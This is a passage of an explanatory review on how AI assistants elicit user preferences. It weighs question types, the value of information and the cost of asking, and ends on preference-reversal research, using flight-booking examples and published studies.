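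If the traveller answers "$75", the assistant still treats 20, 60 and 100 as the only possible values of v, and Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of almost zero, 0.55 and 0.45. B is the better booking, but only by about $15 on average, and there is a 45% chance that C is right. If the traveller had said "$20", the chance that A was wrong would be about one in 800. Eliminating that risk would be worth about 11 cents, so the assistant should book A and ask nothing more.

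After the user answers "$75", one more question is worthwhile. It should be a choice between two flights that break even at $83.33 an hour, the rate at which the booking changes. "B or C?" is such a choice, and asking it is worth about $9 with the $50 noise scale used earlier for choices. An invented pair in which one flight costs $500 more and saves 6 hours breaks even at the same rate but is easier to answer. Asking about that pair is worth about $18 if the noise stays the same.

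Asking for the rate again would help less. Someone who understates the value of their time by 30% will probably do so again, and because the model above assumes that errors average out to zero, the second answer would make the assistant more confident in the wrong number. A choice gives the assistant a different kind of evidence. If the traveller says "$75" and then picks C, the assistant should book C and suspect that the next rate this person states will also be too low.

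## Which kind of question teaches most for the user's effort?

An assistant could ask a traveller one demanding question or several quick ones. The better choice depends on what the answers reveal, how often they are wrong, how long they take and how tiring they are to give.

An assistant can also ask the user to rank several options, or to rate whole options one at a time, for example with stars or a thumbs-up.

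The table shows what several questions are worth for the choice between flights A, B and C, using the $50 noise scale for choices. It treats a ranking as two choices in a row, first the traveller's favourite of all three flights and then the better of the other two. As in the last section, the stated hourly rate is assumed to have a random error of about 30%.

| Question | Value |
|---|---|
| "A or B?" | $13.90 |
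| "Which of the three would you take?" | $22.78 |
| "Put the three in order." | $23.90 |
| "A or B?", then the winner against C | $24.77 |
| "What would you pay to save an hour?" | $30.50 |

Asking the user to rank all three flights is worth only $1.12 more than asking for the favourite, because the order of the other two rarely changes the booking. Their order would matter more if the favourite sold out.

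Asking for an hourly rate is worth the most, but only if enough travellers will name one. If the assistant learns nothing from a refusal and books B, the two comparisons are worth more when more than about one traveller in five refuses. When the robot in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses a form of feedback, it considers the probability that the person will answer in that form, as well as what it expects to learn and the burden on the person.

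### Measuring effort

The simplest measure of effort is time, but a minute of hard thought is more tiring than a minute of clicking. Researchers therefore also use questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Some researchers instead have people compare the kinds of question directly. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, participants reported whether giving ratings or preferences was more mentally demanding.

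A third measure is whether people finish. More of the diabetes patients described in the last section dropped out during swing weighting than during choices. But making many choices is tiring too. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched videos of an assistive robot and compared its possible settings in pairs. They completed about 41 of the 153 possible comparisons in the 30 minutes allowed and became severely fatigued.

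Better-chosen pairs would have helped to a limited extent. The 153 pairs come from 18 settings, and sorting 18 items can take 53 or more comparisons even if every answer is right. At the participants' pace, 53 comparisons would take 39 minutes.

Asking for more detail with each comparison can also burden users. In the user study of *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people who also gave a preference on every feature took longer and felt more frustrated than people who only compared options. People who described only the features that mattered showed no significant increase in time or frustration, but the study was small and could have missed a modest one.

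### Value per question and value per minute

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people took to answer three kinds of question about whether words are positive or negative. It then simulated how many answers a program would need to classify words with 75% accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the total answering time.

| Question | Seconds per answer | Most it can reveal | Answers needed | Total time |
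|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1 bit | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words, and label it | 6.5 | 3 bits | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 6.9 bits | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking provides the most information per question, but picking one word provides slightly more per minute. The gap is only four minutes, so ranking would come out ahead if people picked slightly more slowly. Both methods are clearly better than labelling single words. The times came from real people, but the answers came from simulated annotators based on earlier human ratings.

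For the flights, suppose a comparison takes 30 seconds and a ranking takes a minute. The first comparison ("A or B?") is worth $13.90, or $27.80 per minute, but the second adds only $10.87. A full minute of comparisons is therefore worth $24.77, barely more than the ranking's $23.90.

Value per minute is a sensible guide when the user's time is limited and many useful questions remain. It can be misleading when the assistant will ask only one question. At $1 a minute, the ranking has a net value of $22.90 and the single comparison $13.40, even though the comparison has a higher value per minute.

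### Ratings of whole options

In principle, scores contain all the information that comparisons do. If a traveller scores option B 8 out of 10 and option C 6, the assistant learns which one they prefer and roughly how good they think each is. So if people scored options as accurately as they compare them, comparisons could never teach the assistant more than scores.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that people's scores were often much noisier than their comparisons in experiments on a variety of tasks. A companion analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), proves that with enough answers, whether scoring or comparing works better depends on how noisy each one is and how widely the options vary in quality, but not on the number of options.

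Ratings are noisy partly because people use scales differently, as they do with graded comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight people rate the movements of simulated robots. Each person used between 4 and 12 rating levels, and people often gave different ratings to movements that performed about equally well. Some of those differences may reflect real preferences that the performance score missed, but a program can't easily tell them from noise.

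A thumbs-down for flight B is similarly ambiguous. It could come from the $20 traveller, who wants something cheaper, from the $100 traveller, who wants something faster, or from someone who thinks all three flights are terrible. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies this problem in theory, assuming each user has an unknown personal threshold for a good rating. It finds that a detailed ranking takes far fewer comparisons than ratings.

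Researchers disagree about whether it is quicker to compare two items or rate one. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) treats comparing as faster and easier, while others assume it is slower because the user has to look at two items. A comparison takes longer to read, but a rating on a fine scale may take longer to decide, so ratings are quicker when the items are long and the scale is simple.

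In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) combine the two. Their program must find the best few of 10 to 160 candidates, such as job applicants or product ideas. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one unit of effort and is right 75% of the time, while a comparison takes two or three units and is right 85% of the time. The program can use four units per candidate, and its loss is the gap in quality between its selections and the true best candidates.

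The program does best by rating first. In a typical case with 40 candidates, it spends most of the first half of its budget on ratings, at first spread almost evenly across the candidates. Then it gradually switches to comparing candidates near the cut-off. A traveller choosing among 40 hotels could likewise quickly reject the unsuitable ones and then compare the few that remain.

Using only ratings gave between 1.34 and 15.9 times the loss of the combined method. Ratings mostly separate good candidates from bad ones, but the final decision depends on separating good candidates from slightly better ones. A rough calculation shows that the higher loss isn't due to ratings carrying too little information. If every answer had the same chance of error, a rating would carry 0.19 bits and a comparison 0.39, but a comparison takes twice the effort, so both would give about the same information per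 unit of effort.

Whether ratings are worth adding depends on how much of the budget each comparison uses. When a comparison used two units, comparisons alone did about as well as a mixture of comparisons and ratings. Raising this to three units increased the loss by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, but by only 43% to 88% with the mixture. Using half the budget for ratings and half for comparisons came close to the full method in some cases, but the full method did better in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 29%.

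Goldberger and Rudi simulated all the answers in this study and chose the costs and error rates. Wrong assumptions about those rates usually did limited damage, except when the evaluators were much more accurate than the program assumed. With 160 candidates, its loss was then 74% higher than with the right assumption, because several early thumbs-ups made it overconfident and it started comparing too soon.

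### Seeing several options at once

Rankings looked better than pairwise comparisons in an early test with simulated users. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) used a program that introduced one new option per round. In one version, the user compared it with the previous winner, and in the other, the user inserted it into a ranked list of everything seen so far. Ranking found better options in fewer rounds, especially when answers were noisy. Pairwise answers gave the program little information about how the losing options compared with one another, so it had a poorer basis for choosing what to show next.

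That result compares the methods by round rather than by time. When 50 people recruited online used each method for a minute, they answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking questions, and the job offers they found were about equally good. They were slightly more likely to say that ranking took too much effort, and more of them felt that the pairwise version understood their preferences. Even so, they most often preferred ranking. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that people like the control it gives them and being able to see earlier options.

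Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also preferred ranking. They used both methods to choose among 75 ways of controlling the traffic lights in a busy area, and could stop when satisfied. They answered 20 and 22 pairwise questions, but 8 and 12 ranking questions. The experts agreed on a setting when they used ranking but not when they used pairwise comparisons. Each expert spent longer on whichever method came first, so their times are weak evidence of which method is faster.

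*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for comparing whole groups of a simulated robot's movements. The screen shows an overview of the movements, sorted by similarity. The user selects two groups and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this tool and ordinary pairwise comparison for 21 minutes each.

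Participants gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. They rated the group tool as more efficient and useful, but harder to use. The participant whose robot performed best called the group tool more cognitively demanding. Robots trained with it scored 61% higher on average, but with ten participants this difference wasn't statistically significant.

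The 86.7% figure probably overstates how much more the program learned. Each judgement about two groups counts as one preference per member of the larger group, and these preferences aren't independent. In simulations, final scores were 69% higher when the user chose the groups than with pairs. But when Kompatscher and colleagues limited every method to the same number of preferences, groups suggested by the program did significantly worse than pairs, and groups chosen by the user did somewhat better, but not significantly. The simulated user also had an advantage because it used the true scores to find its groups.

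*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies with people. It assigned 360 people to six ways of giving feedback on text summaries and photo colours, including single ratings, pairwise comparisons and several kinds of ranking. It recommends showing several options together and letting people rank them and show how far apart they are. This provides both a ranking and rough ratings, and lets the user compare each option with the others on the screen.

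### Comparisons against demonstrations and corrections

Robots can also learn when a person shows them what to do or corrects what they did. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, mostly robot movement and driving:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations
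- comparisons between two such groups

The program received about 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback. Both kinds of description generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best on one task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. When the researchers added errors, goals learned from ratings and comparisons lost accuracy faster than goals learned from descriptions. Combining all six kinds matched the best single kind on one task but did no better than average on another.

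No person answered any of these questions. The program calculated each description by averaging the true scores of many similar moments, which a person could hardly do, and the demonstrations came from robots that had already mastered the task. The same number of answers can also take different amounts of effort. The study is good evidence that comparisons aren't always the most informative kind of feedback, but it can't show which kind an assistant should ask people for.

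Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that comparisons narrow the possible goals more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do, if the assistant can get unlimited answers without errors. The proof has two steps:

1. Each of the other kinds of feedback amounts to a set of comparisons. A demonstration says that the chosen behaviour is at least as good as any alternative from the same starting point, and a correction says that the new behaviour is better than the old one. A complete set of comparisons therefore rules out every goal that the other kinds rule out.
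2. Comparisons can also rank behaviours that the other kinds leave unranked, such as two that are both worse than the best. If at least one of these rankings doesn't follow from the other feedback, comparisons rule out more goals.

Suppose a traveller books flight B themselves. This demonstration puts v between $37.50 and $83.33, as before, but doesn't show whether they prefer A or C. If the assistant asks and they say C, v must be above $57.14, and the assistant knows what to book if B sells out.

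The proof assumes that the user can compare any two behaviours, including ones that begin in different situations. This assumption is doubtful for the pairs that give comparisons their advantage. People find it hard to choose between two bad options, and they may have no view on whether a missed connection is worse than a badly worded email to their boss.

Having no view is also different from being indifferent. Suppose a traveller can't decide between saving $250 and getting home for an evening with their daughter. If they were exactly indifferent, raising the saving to $260 would make them prefer it. If they still can't decide, they may have no definite ranking of the two options. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Ou and colleagues reviewed nine methods for learning from human feedback and found that none allowed for missing preferences.

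If the assistant forces an answer in such a case, it will treat an arbitrary choice as a fact about the user's goals. If it lets the user decline, the set of comparisons is no longer complete, and the first step of the proof can fail. A person who can compare the best behaviour with every alternative, but can't rank the alternatives, will teach no more through comparisons than through demonstrations. Someone who can do a task well but can't judge videos of it may teach less through comparisons.

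The assumption of unlimited answers matters just as much. In simulations with 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed the goals most at every point, and comparisons came close only after about 15 pieces. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) had found a similar pattern in simulation, where demonstrations taught a lot at first and then very little. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives an example in which either demonstrations or comparisons can be more informative, depending on the available options.

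These results matter less for a travel assistant than for a robot. The traveller would have to search for flights and choose one to demonstrate the right booking, which is the work they wanted to avoid. A correction takes less effort because the traveller only has to change the flight the assistant proposed.

### Choosing a kind of question

Fewer studies have tested reference points directly with people. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) tested a method similar to Wierzbicki's aspiration and reservation levels. Users ended up with significantly better options than with pairwise comparisons, but found the method more mentally demanding. The paper suggests this was because the method was unfamiliar and its sliders required exact numbers.

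No study has compared all five kinds of question in the table below with the same people and task. The entries therefore combine the results above with those from earlier sections, and some are judgements rather than measurements.

| Kind of question | What an answer reveals | Likely errors | Effort | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | The balance between objectives, and sometimes a firm limit, but no exchange rate | Targets based on habit; wishes that look like limits | A few seconds for rough targets, more for exact levels | Starting a search through many options |
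| Pairwise comparison | Which of two options is better, at most one bit | Frequent when the options are nearly tied, rare when they clearly differ | Low for each answer, but tiring after dozens | Deciding between the leading options |
| Trade-off rating | The exchange rate itself | Often large, and repeated questions may not correct them; some people refuse to answer | Quick to give, but hard to think about | Two or three objectives in familiar units, followed by a choice as a check |
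| Rating of a whole option | Whether an option is good enough, but little about close rivals | Personal scales that differ between people | Very low for a thumbs-up, higher for a fine scale | Shortening a long list |
| Ranking | The order of several options, equal to several comparisons | Mostly between neighbours in the order | About 1.5 to 2 times as long as a comparison when adding one option at a time | A few options that fit on one screen, especially if the favourite may be unavailable |

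## How do language-model assistants choose what to ask and when?

So far the assistant has known that only price and time matter, and has chosen among a few questions about them. A language model can ask about anything, including things nobody listed in advance, such as whether the traveller is bringing a surfboard. It therefore has far more questions to choose from, and after each answer it must decide whether to ask another or act.

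### Open questions and invented cases

The simplest approach is to tell a language model to interview the user. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. One model asks the questions, and a model then reads the transcript and predicts what the user would want in new cases. They tried three kinds of question, which for a flight might look like this:

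- **Open-ended:** "What would spoil this trip for you?"
- **Yes or no:** "Do you mind changing planes?"
- **Edge case:** "Would you take a $350 flight that takes 9 hours but leaves at 5 a.m.?"

An open-ended question can reveal an objective the assistant didn't know about. For example, the traveller who avoided flight B because of its airline might say so.

The version published two years later, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), reports results from 388 people. Each used one method for up to five minutes on one of three tasks: choosing news articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses are valid. Some answered questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged a set of test cases. The paper scored each method by how much, and how quickly, it raised the probability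 that GPT-4 gave to each person's judgements.

Open-ended questions did better than both written descriptions and labelled examples for articles. They also did better than written descriptions for emails, and about as well as them for the bread. People generally found answering yes-or-no questions or labelling edge cases less demanding than writing a description.

In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' written descriptions than with no information. This may be noise, but some participants' rules contradicted their later judgements. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People write rules for the cases they have in mind, and asking about an invented edge case can remind them of a case they forgot.

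The study had only 20 to 30 people for each method and task, so it could detect only fairly large differences. It also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. In early trials with unrestricted conversation, GPT-4 sometimes repeated itself or lost track of the task, so the researchers limited it to one kind of question at a time. Current models should need less restriction.

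A bigger limitation is that GATE leaves the model to choose its questions, and models differ in which information they rate as worth seeking. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* had 11 open-weight models judge whether the same pieces of information were worth pursuing for the same goals. Most correlations between pairs of models' judgements were between 0.20 and 0.60. Two assistants with identical instructions might therefore ask the same traveller quite different questions.

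### Keeping a separate belief about the user

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divide the work between a language model and a small statistical model. Their system, OPEN, recommends news articles in five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The program gives each feature an unknown weight, centred on zero, with a wider spread for features that rank higher.
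3. Each option in a comparison has two of the ten features, which makes 990 possible comparisons. The program picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question, with a sample article for each option.
5. The program updates the weights using the Bradley-Terry model and returns to step 3.

Handa and colleagues tested six combinations of question and prediction method, each with 39 to 48 people, on 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. Given the same answers to OPEN's questions, the statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. When the statistical model made the predictions, OPEN's comparisons worked better than comparisons GPT-4 had chosen. People did significantly worse when they had to interpret the lists of features themselves than when GPT-4 put the features into words.

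People also ranked the ten features by importance, but their rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. This fits the earlier evidence that people are poor at saying directly how much something matters to them.

But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than either kind of comparison. OPEN can't use open-ended answers because its statistical model only accepts choices between two options. The full OPEN system still did better than open-ended questions with GPT-4's predictions, but nobody tested open-ended questions with an explicit belief. OPEN also never adds to its ten features, so if GPT-4 leaves out the one that matters, OPEN can't discover it by asking for more comparisons.

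### Learning from what other people want

OPEN starts from scratch with each user, apart from GPT-4's ranking. An assistant that has served many people can also learn which preferences tend to go together. In the earlier example, flight D was $60 better than B for travellers who accepted both its early start and its bag limit, and $100 worse for everyone else. Asking only about the early start was worth nothing because the two preferences were independent.

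Now suppose half of travellers still accept the early start, but 90% of those also accept the bag limit. If this traveller accepts the early start, D is worth $44 more than B on average, so the assistant can book D without asking about the bag. Asking only about the early start is now worth $22, and asking about the bag as well would raise the total only to $27.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to users the assistant knows nothing about. For example, two people might ask what to do about a headache. One is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen, though she may not know it, and the other is a runner who wants fast relief before a race. The paper's benchmark has 20 to 30 possible preferences for each task, and a typical user cares about two to four of them.

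A method called Pep first fits a simple model to other users' complete preferences. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. GPT-4.1 uses these predictions to write an answer. On the scale below, 0% is a generic answer and 100% is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Each figure is an average over medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions.

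| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask informative questions | 5 | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5% |
| Assume the user has average preferences | 0 | 75.5% |
| Pep | 5 | 80.8% |

Bose and colleagues emphasise Pep's lead over reinforcement learning, but assuming average preferences without asking anything also beat reinforcement learning in three of the four areas. Pep's five questions added only about five points to the score from assuming average preferences. The untrained Llama model had no data about other users, so its low score doesn't show much about its ability to ask questions.

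The trained Llama model learned to ask every user the same sequence of mathematics questions. Pep adapted its questions to the user's answers, but this helped only a little, since it needed six random questions to match its performance with five well-chosen ones. Most of its success came from what it had learned about how preferences correlate.

The users were simulated and chose their answers from fixed lists, which makes the patterns easier to learn than they would be from real conversations. The assistant also chooses badly for people who don't fit the patterns. In the flight example, one traveller in twenty accepts the early start but needs a large bag, and the assistant books them a flight that is $100 worse than B.

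### Deciding whether to ask at all

GATE used a time limit, and Pep a fixed number of questions. An assistant can instead stop when no question is worth its cost, but it then needs probabilities and utilities that nobody has written down. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get them from the language model. At each turn their algorithm does the following:

1. The model gives a probability to each of the user's possible goals.
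2. The program finds the action with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.
3. For each candidate question, the model predicts how likely a user with each goal would be to give each possible answer. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, so the answers can be listed.
4. The program adds each imagined answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities of the goals again. The program then finds the best action under the new probabilities.
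5. The program computes the value of information with the formula given earlier and subtracts the cost of asking.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, the assistant asks it and returns to step 1. Otherwise it acts.

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask until the model's confidence passes a threshold, regardless of what is at stake. Suppose the traveller is booking for a group of ten people who all value an hour equally. "A or B?" is now worth $233 instead of $23.33, although the assistant is as uncertain as before. A confidence threshold would lead to the same decision in both cases, while Dong and colleagues' algorithm would be more likely to ask when booking for the group.

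The researchers tested the algorithm with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which now have successors. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing which of three flights a user would prefer given their five previous choices, and shopping from a vague request. Across tasks, models and costs, the algorithm matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives' thresholds and numbers of questions for each condition. Telling the model to ask when it needed to did better than never asking, but was inconsistent.

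The algorithm did less well when questions were expensive. This table shows Gemini's scores on a combination of the animal and disease tasks:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | **8.64** |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | **7.72** |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | **5.01** |
| 0.10 | **2.28** | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | **0** (never ask) | −0.96 |

With accurate estimates, the algorithm would do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when it estimates that a question will help. The last row therefore suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions. Step 4 may be part of the cause. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs after each possible answer average out to the belief before it, but a language model's fresh estimates may not. If the model becomes too confident after each imagined answer, the algorithm will overestimate the value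 of every question. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals.

Dong and colleagues supplied the candidate questions and actions in advance, so the test covers when to ask much better than what to ask. They also penalized every question equally, although a real traveller may find the fifth question more annoying than the first.

### Asking in open-ended conversation

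REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, builds on the scored guesses about the user's meaning described earlier. In their question-answering test, the language model writes five guesses and five possible questions. For each pairing of a question and a guess, the model plays the user and writes a reply as if that guess were right, producing 25 replies in all. After each reply, it updates the guesses, then drafts and grades the response it would give. Before asking the user anything, REVOIR compares the best question with acting immediately.

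A second test simulated cooking in text, with users who had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The table gives the share of preferences each method satisfied. REVOIR used Llama 3.1 70B, an old model. It has two figures, one for users like those in its examples and one for new users.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |
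| Always ask | about 50% |
| REVOIR without example users | 51.5% and 49.5% |
| REVOIR with example users | 58.8% and 56.0% |

REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. Roughly half its lead over that model came from reading descriptions of other users, which again shows how useful it is to know what people tend to want. The program could also compare plans using the benchmark's scoring formula, although it had to guess the preferences that went into it. A real assistant has no such formula and would have to rely more on the model's judgement of what makes a good dinner.

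The question-answering test had no such formula, and the gains were smaller. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, answers scored 0.49 out of 1 when the model asked no questions. A realistic ceiling is 0.62, the score when the model was given the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. REVOIR reached 0.54 with about two questions and 0.55 with between five and six. A version that maximised information gain asked as many as nine and stayed below 0.54. Generating 20 responses and taking a vote on whether to ask scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.56, but used far more computation.

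The penalty for asking was also lenient. In one typical setting, the assistant incurred no penalty for a question of up to 100 words and a reply of up to 50, no matter how many questions it had already asked. The penalty would need to include the interruption itself to reflect how most users feel about being asked.

### When acting is the better question

Most methods for choosing questions assume that the conversation ends when the assistant acts, but it often continues. For example, the assistant can put flight B on hold, and the traveller can reply that they want something cheaper. REVOIR therefore counts what the assistant would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting.

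Suppose each message costs the traveller $3 of their time. If the assistant holds B and everyone who would be better off with A or C says so, all three travellers get their best flight, which is worth $40. Only two of the three have to write a message, so the average cost is $2 and acting first has a net value of $38. Asking "A or B?" has a net value of $20.33. Asking "What would you pay to save an hour?" has a net value of only $37, even if the answer is error-free, because the $60 traveller has to reply too.

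Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran their question-answering test in two versions, one where the first answer was final and one where the simulated user could correct it. With Llama 3.1 8B, allowing corrections led REVOIR to ask fewer questions and give slightly better answers, and its total of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method asked more questions and had a higher total. At its best, the information-gain version scored 0.58 with 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 0.57 and 3.6 for REVOIR.

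In this test, users objected whenever an answer missed what they meant, but travellers may not know that a better flight exists, or may not bother to say so. If only half of the travellers who would prefer A or C speak up, the net value of holding B falls from $38 to $19, and asking "A or B?" becomes slightly better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR also coped with an inattentive simulated user, but no real users took part.

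### What models do without the calculation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a reasoning model could weigh these considerations without a separate program. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and let it decide when to ask. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions. Its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently, and stayed worse than REVOIR's. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. Their other tests included Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which, like GPT-5.4-mini, are small models from older generations.

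Asking fewer questions after more reasoning is a problem because a model can't work out which of several meanings a user has in mind by thinking harder about the answer to one of them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested more directly whether models respond to the penalty for asking a question. When a simulated robot arm dropped an object, the model had to either name the cause (such as a weak grip or a heavy object) or ask a person. The right repair carried a penalty of 1 unit. A wrong one carried a total penalty of 11, including the time to undo it and start again. The person named the true cause 80% of the time, gave a useless answer 15% of the time, and named a wrong cause 5% of the time.

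Whether the robot should ask or act depends on how often its own diagnosis is right. If it is right 40% of the time and a question carries a penalty of 3, the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If it is right 80% of the time, the expected penalty is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The models diagnosed dropped objects correctly only about a third of the time, so they should have asked every time when the penalty for a question was 1 or 3, and never when it was 6 or 10.

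None of the six did. The table shows how often each one asked when the instructions stated the cost.

| Model | How often it asked as the cost rose from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Always |
| Pixtral-12B | Always |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Always |
| InternVL3-8B | Between 77% and 97% of the time |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Between 19% and 29% of the time |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Depended on the wording of the instructions, not on the cost |

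The models' reported confidence was no better a guide. Qwen reported a confidence of 50 for every dropped object. Cosmos-Reason2 reported 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that a robot's decision to ask should depend on its measured accuracy and the stated costs, not on the model's reported confidence.

The wording of the person's answer also affected accuracy. Qwen's accuracy after asking was 79% when the person named a cause from the model's list, but 54% when the person described what happened instead ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"). Two of the four models in this test had little trouble with such descriptions.

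These six are small open models, and Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 already have successors. The questions were also about the causes of failures rather than anyone's preferences. Leading models probably estimate their own accuracy better, but GPT-6 Astra's results on the web tasks suggest that this doesn't guarantee they ask well. Developers can also guide a model with written rules about when to ask (see "How can an assistant be designed so that unanswered questions do little damage?").

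### Questions the user can answer

Even a highly relevant question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. A traveller can say whether they have a meeting on Friday evening, but not how often flight B arrives late. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem in software work, where people who report a bug often don't know how the program works internally.

Researchers removed details from real bug reports and let a model ask about them before a coding agent attempted the repair. GPT-5 played the person who had reported the bug and could use only the original report to answer. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask answerable questions about the details that most affected the repair and to avoid repetitive or generic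 questions.

| Who asked | Questions per bug | Share answerable | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI asked about two fewer questions per bug than GPT-5, and the number of bugs each fixed was within three of the other's, out of 250. Still, most of CLARITI's questions were unanswerable or redundant. GPT-5 now has stronger successors, which may ask better questions.

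CLARITI and GPT-5 had the same share of answerable questions, so CLARITI's advantage came from what it asked about. It asked about the error itself, such as the message the user saw, in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. Error details were also most strongly associated with a successful repair, although the estimates for the different kinds of information overlapped.

Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as copying an error message, giving a version number or running a command. Unanswerable ones often asked about the program's internal workings. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a version of CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, the coding agent fixed 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions. The researchers think the useless exchanges distracted the agent.

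This definition of "answerable" is only an approximation, because the person who reported a bug might know something they never wrote down, or be able to find it out by running a test. They might also have forgotten details that are in the report. For one bug, GPT-5 asked only questions that the report couldn't answer, GPT-5 nano asked only for information it had already been given, and CLARITI asked nothing.

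## Does asking change what users want or how they judge the result?

The calculations so far assume that v, the value of an hour, exists before the assistant asks about it, and that answering doesn't change it, though the answer may be noisy or biased. Many psychologists think this assumption is often wrong because people partly construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. Answering can also change how carefully users check what the assistant does next.

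### Prices that contradict choices

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose one imaginary bet from each of several pairs. Every pair had a safe bet and a long shot with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

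Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it, but most students asked more for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did so in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Carelessness would have produced both kinds, so it can't be the whole explanation. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted them.

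Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice has no such starting point. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payoff, but priced the safe bets about right. In a second experiment, a bigger prize raised the price people put on a long shot but didn't make them choose it more often. A bigger possible loss made them choose it less often but didn't lower the price. People in this experiment named buying prices, which were lower, and reversals became less common but didn't disappear.

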